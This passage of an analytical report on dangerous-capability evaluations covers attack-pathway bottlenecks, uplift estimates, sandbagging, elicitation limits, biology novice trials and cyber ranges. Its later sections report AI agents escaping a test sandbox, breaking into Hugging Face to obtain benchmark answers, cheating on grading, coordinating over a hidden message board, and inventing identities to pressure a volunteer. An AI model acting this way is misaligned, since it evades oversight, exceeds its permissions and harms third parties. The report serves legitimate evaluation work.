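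The cost estimates will probably stay accurate longer than the success rates, since they describe work done without AI. Evaluators can therefore keep the list of costly steps and rerun the tests for each new model, adding harder challenges once models can solve the old ones. The estimates still need occasional updates, because attackers change their methods when one phase becomes cheap.

### SaferAI's estimates of uplift

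In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI and elsewhere estimated how much AI would improve an attacker's chances of success at each step of an attack. Murray and colleagues, who developed the method, think probability is easier to apply across risk domains than cost.

In the first three of the method's six steps, analysts create attack scenarios, divide them into parts, and estimate how well attackers do without AI. They then pick benchmarks as indicators of a model's ability, ask experts what a given benchmark result would mean for each part of the attack, and combine the answers in a simulation that includes the experts' uncertainty in the overall estimate.

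Barrett and colleagues used two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that a model must detect, exploit or repair. An expert might have to estimate how likely attackers would be to get into a network if their AI model could solve a certain Cybench puzzle. Each expert had to make 50 such estimates for a single scenario, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of ability.

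The team invited 43 cyber security experts, and nine agreed to take part in a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them and then revise them. These experts covered only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business. For the other eight scenarios, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

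On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were much further off, at up to 70% lower than the human experts'. In some cases the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

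The human experts weren't always consistent either. One gave an estimate that was a third of the figure for attackers without AI, apparently because they ignored that figure. Another gave the same answer for every level of ability. A reasonable expert whose estimate is far from the group's average should report a wide range of uncertainty, but the correlation between distance from the average and width of the range varied from 0.08 to 0.8.

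Barrett and colleagues estimated that AI as of October 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios they modelled. The best Cybench result they used was 55%. They also modelled an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks, which raised the estimated risk much further. Today's leading models are probably closer to that level of capability, so the lower estimates shouldn't be taken as current.

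The estimated risk fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by a top state and ransomware against a large company. The simulated experts thought that AI tools could mislead attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall seems to come from how the experts expressed uncertainty.

Suppose the number of attacks without AI is most likely 5 but could be anywhere from 1 to 100. The formula Barrett and colleagues use for quantities gives an average of (1 + 4 × 5 + 100) / 6 = 20.2. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value at 5 but narrows the range to between 4 and 6, the average falls by three quarters, to 5.

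### Which tactics gained most

To rank the tactics, Barrett and colleagues used Shapley values, a standard way to divide a total among the factors that produced it. An attack's chance of success is the product of its steps' chances, so each step's value reduces to the logarithm of its own improvement:

log(probability with AI / probability without AI)

Suppose that AI raises the chance of getting into a network (Initial Access) from 20% to 40%, of running malicious code (Execution) from 50% to 75%, and of moving to other computers (Lateral Movement) from 90% to 95%. An attack that needs all three steps then has a 28.5% chance of success, up from 9%. On a logarithmic scale, Initial Access accounts for 60% of this improvement, Execution for 35%, and Lateral Movement for 5%.

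Barrett and colleagues name Execution, Impact and Initial Access as the tactics with the most uplift. Their detailed results also include Lateral Movement and Privilege Escalation (gaining more powerful access rights). The pattern varied a lot between scenarios. Initial Access, for example, was among the largest contributors in many but had a negative value in some, possibly because of the same problem with averages.

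Some tactics could not rank high because the team didn't estimate uplift for those that already had at least an 85% chance of success. The team left them out to save effort. This omission is fairly harmless, since making such a tactic certain to succeed would raise the attack's chance of success by less than a fifth.

Reconnaissance and Resource Development are a bigger problem. In some scenarios, Barrett and colleagues set the chance of success for both tactics to 100%, reasoning that an attack doesn't begin until attackers have chosen a target and gathered their tools. They expect AI to help with both, but the model counts the benefit under later tactics, as when better research on a victim makes a phishing email more convincing.

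The benchmarks may also have influenced the result. Neither directly tests social engineering (deceiving people into giving attackers what they want), so the experts had to use a model's results on puzzles and software flaws to judge how well it would do this. Barrett and colleagues want further benchmarks to fill this gap.

In one scenario, an initial access broker steals passwords and sells them, a step that many attackers already share. Buyers can use the passwords for ransomware, espionage or fraud, so an AI model that helps brokers could increase several kinds of attack at once. Barrett and colleagues counted only the harm from ransomware, and they suggest connecting their model of the broker to models of what different buyers do next.

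The market for stolen passwords also makes it harder to value a test of intrusion skills. A group that can cheaply buy access to a network gains little from an AI model that can break in. A broker who sells access may gain much more, because every extra break-in gives it more to sell. Modelling each group separately would leave out the possibility that lower costs for brokers could reduce the price of access for everyone else.

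### Where the rankings agree

The rankings use different names for similar steps, so any comparison is approximate. The table matches Initial Access with delivery and exploitation. It matches Resource Development with weaponization because both include preparing malicious tools.

| Step | Center for Threat-Informed Defense: choke point | Rodriguez and colleagues: cost | Barrett and colleagues: uplift |
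|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Low by default | Second, 19% | Sometimes fixed at 100% success |
| Preparing tools | Low by default | First, 36% | Sometimes fixed at 100% success |
| Getting in | Depends on the technique | 18% for two phases together | Among the top three |
| Running malicious code | Depends on the technique | No separate phase | Among the top three |
| Final theft or damage | Low by default | Third, 18% | Among the top three |

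The rankings differ most on preparation. It accounts for more than half of an attack's cost on average, but it scores low as a choke point, and Barrett and colleagues' models often can't show any uplift for it. The difference comes mostly from what each team counts. All three teams could accept the same facts about how attackers build malware and still rank that step very differently.

The cost and uplift rankings both put the final theft or damage near the top, but its choke point score is low because no steps follow it. In a catastrophe, the last step often requires the most specialised skill, such as operating a power facility's equipment, yet a ranking based on connections between steps would tend to rank it low.

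Agreement between the cost and uplift rankings wouldn't prove much on its own, because both rely on security experts' judgements. Where they differ, the difference is still useful if it shows what a tester needs to find out. For reconnaissance, a test could compare how long attackers take with and without a model, and how often their subsequent attacks succeed. The time comparison would correspond to the cost ranking, and the success rates would show the benefit that Barrett and colleagues assign to later tactics.

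### Why defenders and evaluators need different rankings

Prevalence and actionability are good criteria for a company defending its network, because it wants to know which techniques it is likely to face and what it can do about them. An evaluator of AI models wants to know at which steps a new capability would change what attackers can do, and these are often not the steps that rank highest on prevalence and actionability.

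Common techniques are often common because they already work, so a model that improves them may add little. A rare technique may be rare because few people can carry it out, in which case an AI model could make it common, and a list based on past attacks would give little warning. But some techniques are rare because attackers have no use for them, so rarity alone isn't a reason to test.

Actionability scores can mislead evaluators. The Center searched public collections of detections and controls and found none for rootkits, which hide malicious software deep in a computer. Rootkits therefore score zero for actionability, and the Center argues that most defenders should spend their limited resources elsewhere. But the lack of a good defence gives evaluators a reason to worry more about a model that can write rootkits. The Center does let users change which defences count towards the score.

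The ranking by cost is closer to what evaluators need, because Rodriguez and colleagues designed it to choose AI tests. But it describes the work of a Google expert, who can already build malware and study a target. A less skilled attacker may be unable to do this work however much they spend, so the dollar savings could greatly understate the importance of a model that supplies the missing skill. Repeating the survey for attackers with different skills would show which bottlenecks change.

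SaferAI's method comes closest to measuring uplift directly, but it relies on experts to guess what a benchmark score means for a real attack. The human experts' estimates varied most for quantities that capability tests can't measure well, such as the number of attackers and the damage from each attack. A better hacking test would only partly reduce this uncertainty. Evidence about who uses AI for crime, and how often, might reduce it more.

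Extending any of these rankings beyond cyber security would require a common measure. Connections between steps are hard to count in fields that have no equivalent of ATT&CK, and cost can be misleading when the obstacle is another person's decision. For example, an order for a regulated biological material may take only an hour and a modest payment to place, but almost every such order fails because the supplier checks the customer. A ranking by cost would put this step near the bottom, even though a ranking by probability of success would show that it is one of the hardest in the pathway.

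## What passing or failing a test of a shared step shows

Once testers have chosen a shared step, they need to know what they can conclude from the result. The hope is that one failed test could clear a model of many pathways at once. That argument has four premises:

1. Every listed pathway requires the step.
2. The test measures whether the model can complete the step or help someone else complete it.
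3. The model fails, even though testers made every effort to help it succeed.
4. Nobody can complete the step by other means.

If all of these are true, the model doesn't open any of the listed pathways. The argument fails without the claim about other means, because a model can also open a pathway by helping with the remaining steps. For example, a model that is useless in the laboratory could still plan an attack for a group that has hired a biologist.

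In practice, groups can usually complete the shared step some of the time by other means. The argument then gives an upper limit, because a pathway can't be more likely to succeed than a step it requires. Suppose that groups complete the step 1% of the time without the model, and that the model doesn't help with it. Each pathway that requires the step then succeeds at most 1% of the time, however many such pathways there are, even if the model makes all the other steps certain.

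Failing a test of a necessary step can rule out many pathways, but passing it doesn't show that any of them would succeed. Even if the model makes the shared step certain, each pathway succeeds only as often as its remaining steps do, which could be almost never or almost always.

However, the limit applies only to a single attempt. If a model makes the other steps so easy that twenty groups try, each with a 1% chance of completing the shared step, the chance that at least one completes it is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

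Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that when a model completes a task, testers know it can do at least that much, but when it fails, they know only that their own attempts didn't work. Failing a test of a shared step would tell testers more about the pathways than passing it would, but they can be much less sure that a failure reflects what the model can do.

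Whether the test measures the step is a matter of construct validity, discussed earlier. The other premises have problems of their own.

### Several ways to carry out one threat

The more ways there are to cause a harm, the fewer steps they all share. Irregular, the company (also known as Pattern Labs) whose hacking challenges Google DeepMind used, describes this with requirement sets in *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* (2025). A requirement set is a combination of capabilities, each at a minimum level, that is enough to carry out a threat model. Most threat models have several sets, and an AI model poses the risk if it meets any one of them.

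Irregular finds a model's level by running tasks of increasing difficulty several times each and noting where the success rate falls to a chosen threshold, such as 10%. The table shows three invented sets of requirements for an AI agent that attacks a large company's network.

| Way in | Phishing | Exploiting flaws | Moving between computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trick an employee | Level 3 | Not needed | Level 2 |
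| Use a software flaw | Not needed | Level 4 | Level 2 |
| Log in with a stolen password | Not needed | Not needed | Level 3 |

A model that is excellent at phishing but can't move between computers doesn't meet any of the sets. If it reaches level 2 at that, it meets the first. Irregular similarly argues that a model that can only write targeted phishing emails is irrelevant to attacks on large corporate networks, but that some basic skill at exploitation and moving through the network changes the risk dramatically.

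Moving between computers is the only capability in all three sets, so it is the obvious one to test. To rule out every set, testers have to test it at the lowest level that any set requires. A model at level 2 would fail a level 3 test but could still get in by tricking an employee. Adding pathways can reduce that lowest level but never raise it, so a test that covers more pathways is easier to pass and will rule out risks less often.

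Testers can also rule out a pathway by combining failures on several tests. The self-copying AI described earlier can either hijack computers or rent them, so failing at intrusion alone doesn't rule out its pathway. Failing at both intrusion and covert buying would rule it out, provided nobody gives the AI a computer. A small group of tests that includes at least one step from every requirement set may be easier to find than a single step that appears in all of them.

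Experts can also be wrong about which steps are necessary. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of thinking up new biological threats, which experts generally regard as a bottleneck. A model that is bad at this could still help an attacker in ways that nobody tested, such as improving a known method.

### What a failure shows about the model

A model's score can depend heavily on the tools testers give it. In an example from Barnett and Thiergart, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of one type of software flaw in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. Another project, Naptime, gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. Anyone who relied on the first result would have concluded that the model lacked a capability it had.

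Testers still have this problem. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes how two weeks of work on a leading model's tools and instructions raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The institute acknowledges that it may underestimate what models can do, because it often can't fine-tune them and doesn't give them as much computing power as possible.

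A model can also fail a test by chance. UK AISI usually runs each task ten times per model, and a model that succeeds 26% of the time would still fail all ten attempts about one time in twenty. If an attacker can easily retry the step, a 26% success rate is nearly as useful as certain success.

Barnett and Thiergart think a model's test failures are more informative about misuse than about an AI acting on its own. To rule out misuse, testers only have to be better than attackers at getting a capability out of the model. They can probably outperform amateurs, especially if they have a version of the model without safety training. They may not outperform a state, and they lose much of their advantage if someone steals or publishes the model's weights.

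An AI acting on its own might use capabilities that no tester managed to elicit. It might also sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test. UK AISI found that models could sandbag when told to. It also searched more than 2,700 test transcripts and found no sign that models planned to do so unprompted. The search covered models released by October 2025 and relied largely on their written reasoning, so it is limited evidence about current models.

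Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can't establish an upper bound on what a model can do. This seems right if the bound has to be certain, but developers rarely need certainty. A model that falls far short after experts have spent weeks trying to elicit a capability is much less likely to have it than one that nearly passes. The Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving a margin in case elicitation techniques improve and treating each result as valid for a limited time.

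### Hired experts, bought tools and other models

Substitution means using something other than the tested model to complete a step. In the earlier example, groups completed the shared step 1% of the time without the model. If one group in ten can hire someone who does it reliably, the upper limit for each pathway rises to 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.01) = 10.9%. The same test result for the same model then rules out much less.

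*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, compares an actor's money, skills and equipment to the rungs of a ladder. AI can add some of the missing rungs. A novice who lacks most rungs gains little from a model that supplies one, while a well-equipped laboratory might need only that one. When a model fails a test, the result therefore rules out pathways only for particular actors, and testers should specify which ones.

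Some substitutes are easy to find, such as an insider or a broker who sells stolen passwords.

People can also learn to do a step themselves. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that biosecurity experts rely too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and a whole procedure in weeks to months, but that diagnosing an undocumented problem takes years of experience. If they are right, a model's failure to teach basic technique rules out very little, while its failure to provide expert judgement could matter a great deal. Their estimates come from their own laboratory experience, not from a trial.

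Machines can replace some manual skill. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in biology, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot, which assembled DNA. A test of whether a model can teach someone to assemble DNA by hand would not detect this route.

The substitute can also be another AI model. The Frontier Model Forum warns that testers usually assess models one at a time, although an attacker could use one model for ideas and another for the details. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes one such combination, in which general-purpose agents run some of the workflows of specialised biological design tools. The agent and the design tool might both fail a test of the whole task if each were tested alone.

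Openly available models make such combinations harder to prevent. In 2025, UK AISI estimated that they were four to eight months behind the best closed models. If an open model can already do a step, a developer learns almost nothing about the pathway from a new model's failure at that step, because attackers can use the open model instead. The developer also learns little from a success, because attackers gain nothing they didn't already have.

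### When the AI acts alone

An AI that acts without human allies has no staff, laboratory or legal identity, so it has fewer ways around a step it can't do. It could still pay people or deceive them into helping, but that would take other capabilities, which testers can measure. This makes it easier to argue that nobody else can supply the step than it is with human attackers. However, it is harder to argue that testers measured the most the model can do, because the AI may use its capabilities better than they did, or hide them during testing.

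A model may also get help from other agents. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, in the weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, models in training used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits that nobody had asked for. After OpenAI fixed the flaws the models had used and resumed training, agents rebuilt their communication channel within days. A test that gives each agent its own isolated computer would miss this kind of cooperation.

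### The Frontier Model Forum's three assessments

The Frontier Model Forum describes three common ways to argue that a model's capabilities pose an acceptable risk. Each relies on a different assumption.

| Assessment | Method | Reassuring result | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | Compare the model with one already judged safe | It is weaker, or similar and has the same safeguards | The benchmarks track dangerous capabilities |
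| Bottleneck | Test a step that experts think holds attackers back | The model doesn't remove the obstacle | Attackers can't avoid the step |
| Threat simulation | Simulate a large part of a pathway | The model adds little to the chance of success | The simulation is realistic and large enough to detect an effect |

A test of a shared step is a bottleneck assessment that covers several pathways. If a model overcomes every bottleneck experts can identify, the Forum suggests adding safeguards as a precaution or moving to a threat simulation. Passing a test of a shared step is therefore mainly a reason to test the remaining steps in each pathway.

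A threat simulation is an end-to-end test that covers a large part of a pathway instead of one step. Testers don't have to know which step is the bottleneck, because participants run into it themselves. If the rules allow it, participants can also find a way around a step that experts thought was necessary. For an AI acting alone, testers can run the simulation on computers without recruiting anyone.

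Simulations with human participants are slow and expensive. An organiser of a 2025 laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), reports that the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. The trial covered only one threat model, whereas a test of a shared step might cover several.

Bottleneck tests and simulations are more useful together. The Forum suggests using simulations to find out which scores on a bottleneck test correspond to real success. This has become more important in biology, where developers used to treat a score well below expert level as evidence of low risk. Models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks, so METR considers those benchmarks insufficient for assessing risk.

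### Written plans and laboratory work

The best evidence on how success at one step relates to success at several comes from biology. UK AISI asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory instructions (a protocol) for recovering a virus. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). UK AISI doesn't name the models, but its report covers those released by October 2025.

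The 4.7 figure is a ratio of odds, so people with a model were less than 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 10% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, 4.7 times the odds would correspond to about 34% of the group with a model.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues found a similarly large effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which covers work that people can do on a computer. Novices with access to several models from mid-2025 were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices weren't getting everything they could out of them.

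Laboratory work gave a different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. For eight weeks, from June to August 2025, both groups worked on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with safety classifiers turned off. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available in August.

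The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference wasn't statistically significant.

Participants with AI did get further. They had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that using a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

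The trial is weak evidence that the models had no effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Like other uplift studies, it also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

These studies fit the idea that passing a test of one step doesn't show that the whole pathway is feasible. A model can greatly improve a novice's written plan without measurably improving the chance that the novice carries it out. But the studies used different participants and tasks, so the gap between their results doesn't cleanly measure how much difficulty laboratory work adds.

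### A bottleneck in the wrong place

Many people took the trial as evidence that a lack of hands-on skill was the obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this for the DNA task by reading participants' conversations with the models and their lab notebooks. Before any lab work, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments and a suitable method for joining them, which can be done entirely on a computer.

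In the original analysis, nearly everyone who asked for materials chose correctly. But many asked for several fragments, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones.

| Participants with AI models | Original analysis | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the right fragments | 56 | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | Not separated | 29 |
| Produced the correct DNA | 12 | 12 |
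| Apparent success rate of the hands-on work | 21% | 41% |

The models had often given wrong advice, so much of the apparent laboratory bottleneck was a computer task that the models had failed. If all 60 people had used the right fragments and method, and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have produced the correct DNA instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

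The distinction matters because better models may make fewer mistakes without giving novices manual skill. According to the reanalysis, models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back. A developer who had relied on novices' lack of manual skill would have expected the obstacle to novices to last much longer.

The results also partly support the argument that basic laboratory skills are easy to learn. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells within eight weeks, although Hong and colleagues had expected this task to be much harder. But hardly anyone in either group completed the whole sequence, so it doesn't follow that a novice could learn everything an attack requires in that time.

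### What later trials add

A new trial with current models could well find a larger effect, but that wouldn't show that an attacker could complete the whole pathway. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a scenario in which a repeat of the laboratory trial found that AI made success five times as likely. They associated that result with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, presumably because an attacker would still have to complete other steps.

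No later laboratory trial of similar size appears to have replaced the 2025 one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, still cites that trial as evidence on laboratory tasks, but also reports that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. Many participants in the 2025 trial lacked accurate guidance, but a model's ability to provide it doesn't show that a novice can complete the work.

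The AI developer Reflection ran a smaller trial before releasing its model Beam. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), ten novices used Beam and ten used another model, Kimi K3, to plan how to reconstruct a virus. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help. The trial is weak evidence either way, because it was very small, included no laboratory work and had no group that used only the internet. It was designed to show whether Beam adds to the risk from a model people can already use. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

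METR proposes running large trials about every six months and using cheaper tests for models released in between. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap once the participants are there. Under this approach, a developer might release a model before the next trial has shown whether its safeguards are strong enough. METR considers this tolerable only if the developer can tighten the safeguards afterwards, which it can't do once it has published the model's weights.

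## Evidence on intrusion, procurement and persistence

The 2025 laboratory trial tested skills that only biological pathways require. Intrusion, procurement and persistence are more plausible chokepoints because steps with these names appear in pathways from several risk domains. Intrusion means breaking into computers. Procurement means obtaining money, computing power or materials. Persistence means an AI model keeps running on computers it has acquired, even if its developer wants to shut it down.

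The evidence on intrusion is much better than the evidence on procurement or persistence. Evaluators tested intrusion repeatedly in 2026, and in July AI agents broke into a real company's systems. The main published tests of procurement and persistence are from 2025 and cover only what an AI can do online.

### Intrusion on simulated networks

Intrusion is a step in the infrastructure attack described earlier and in one of the self-copying AI's two routes. It is also a step in most ransomware and espionage, and in many ways of stealing an AI model's weights.

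The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests intrusion with narrow tasks and cyber ranges. Each narrow task tests a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. The cyber ranges are simulated company networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack from start to finish. AISI built the ranges because a real attack can take dozens of steps across many computers, and a model that has each skill may still fail to combine them.

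One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 computers. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. A later version of the model completed it in six of ten attempts and completed another range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. Both ranges simulate small networks that nobody is defending, and the model starts with a foothold inside.

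AISI then built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) gives results for the hardest so far, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra, the model that crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold in September, solved it in every completed run, as did its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

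The attacks were also cheap. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. $168 would pay for about forty minutes of a security expert's work at the $500,000 annual salary that Google DeepMind's researchers assumed.

Several test conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run company. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no person or AI to respond to alarms. A set-up mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But Zorz notes that better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved the results. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the result is more direct evidence about an AI acting alone than about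 misuse.

The lack of defenders is probably the most important limitation, because avoiding discovery is the one step that all three example pathways require. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* suggests that this skill has improved less than others. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, average success rose from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51% to 52% on evasion.

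Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's successes didn't extend to fully hardened targets. This is a little surprising, since OpenAI defines its Critical threshold by what a model can do to hardened systems, and AISI also calls Zero Energy hardened. The organisations probably tested different targets and meant different things by "hardened". To judge whether a model could get into a particular power facility, readers therefore need to know which defences the test included.

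### How quickly intrusion is improving

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, tracks the length of the narrow tasks that models can complete. AISI works out how long each task would take a human expert and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this task length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Over a year, task length would grow a little under threefold at the slower rate and nearly sixfold at the faster one. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

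AISI's tasks are now almost too easy to measure these models. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. To keep scores comparable, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a task length. Experts have timed only a little over a third of the tasks, and the other times are estimates. The trend is good evidence that intrusion skills improved quickly up to the spring of 2026, but it can't show the length of task that today's models could complete.

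Attackers don't have to wait long for an open-weight model that can replace a closed one and lacks its safeguards. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on the narrow tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and was about seven months behind on the ranges. Open models had trailed closed ones by six to ten months through most of 2025.

If the newer gap holds, an open model could match GPT-6 Astra (released in September 2026) between January and April 2027. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the sudden improvement that began with Mythos Preview. If an open model does, nobody will be able to withdraw it, and users will be able to remove its safeguards.

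Intrusion therefore qualifies as a chokepoint, but its importance depends on the target. An attacker using a leading model without safeguards already gets into small, undefended networks much of the time. Better models can't add much there, because an easy step has a low achievement worth. Nobody has published comparable evidence of how often models get into networks with alert defenders, so testers would probably learn more from adding defenders to a range than from building another range without them.

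### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure and spread to several internal systems over a weekend. The agents had gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several login credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with public models or datasets. At the time of publication, it didn't know which AI model was responsible.

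Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents ran on its models. It had been testing the limits of their abilities on ExploitGym, a benchmark of difficult hacking tasks. For these tests, it had made the models less likely to refuse and left out the safeguards it uses for customers. The models weren't supposed to have open internet access, but they found a previously unknown software flaw and used it to get out. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the tasks and broke in to get them.

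OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) attributed most of the intrusion to a research model that the company never meant to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. It also traced the agents' unauthorised communication to May, when agents in training began leaving messages for each other on a shared internal service. OpenAI's security team happened to erase this message board when it rebuilt the service in early July, but agents had set up a new one by 8 July.

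The difficulty of the tasks seems to have contributed to the intrusion. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating. They carried on because they expected stricter marking than OpenAI was using, so the intrusion didn't improve their scores. Some agents refused to take part, but the others continued without them.

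Hugging Face's own AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, safeguards blocked the requests because the material looked like an attack, so the staff ran GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own computers instead. Restricting a capability as widely useful as intrusion can evidently hinder defenders too, at least when the safeguards can't distinguish them from attackers.

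A second case became public on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber test that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious incident, an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused.

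AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they didn't have to escape from anything. AISI had also misconfigured some runs, which made the task appear unsolvable within the rules. But agents behaved this way in some correctly configured runs too. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

### A misuse test and a loss-of-control pathway

OpenAI ran ExploitGym to learn what its models could do in an attack. The models then used the same abilities to escape the test and break into another company's systems, although nobody had told them to. Descriptions of misuse and loss-of-control pathways already listed intrusion as a step in both. The incident is strong evidence that the two pathways can require the same capability, rather than different capabilities with the same label.

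The incident meets the criteria for sameness fairly well. The agents had to find flaws, use them and move between computers, as a criminal would, and they faced a real company's defences. OpenAI concluded that the abilities AISI measured on its ranges carry over to real settings. This lends some support to using one test result in both risk domains, though a single incident can't establish how reliable the prediction is.

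The evidence is a weaker match for attacks that must reach one particular target. OpenAI's agents looked for solutions on several services and used whichever ones they could get into. A group that wants to shut down a particular power facility can't switch to an easier one without giving up its aim.

The agents also completed only part of a loss-of-control pathway. They were trying to cheat on a test, and neither company's account describes a model copying its own weights. The models ran on OpenAI's computers throughout, so OpenAI could end the test runs and lock away the research model. A model that had already copied itself elsewhere would have been much harder to stop.

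How often a model starts such an attack depends on more than its capability. After the incident, OpenAI measured how likely a model was to compromise its surroundings during ExploitGym. The rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. This change in set-up affected the model's behaviour far more than its capability. In a misuse pathway, a person supplies the intention to attack, so testers mainly need to know about the model's capability, but for an AI acting alone they also need to know how it behaves.

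OpenAI has since changed its training and monitoring, but the behaviour may persist. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the newer model also acted outside its permitted scope in independent tests.

Both incidents began during capability evaluations. A test of intrusion gives a model with few safeguards a hard problem and rewards it for breaking in, which is close to the start of a loss-of-control pathway. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anyone who tests shared steps first should therefore budget for isolation and monitoring, even if they care only about misuse.

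The agents' behaviour also helps explain why many pathways share some steps. On the message board, some agents stopped their own tasks and began collecting access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. Such resources help with almost any goal, so pathways that have little else in common are likely to include acquiring them.

### Procurement of money and computing power

Covert buying appears in all three example pathways, although "procurement" probably covers several capabilities. The most useful division for testing is between things an AI can obtain entirely online, mainly money and computing power, and physical goods that someone has to ship and receive.

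The best test of online procurement comes from RepliBench, a benchmark that AISI published in 2025 to measure how close models were to being able to copy themselves. It divides the job into obtaining the model's weights, obtaining resources, copying the model onto new computers, and staying there. The resource tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

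UK AISI found that the five best models of the third quarter of 2025 did better at obtaining money and computing power than at the later stages. But the tasks are simplified, and success on them doesn't guarantee success in a real setting, where a provider can change its checks, ask for more documents or close an account weeks later.

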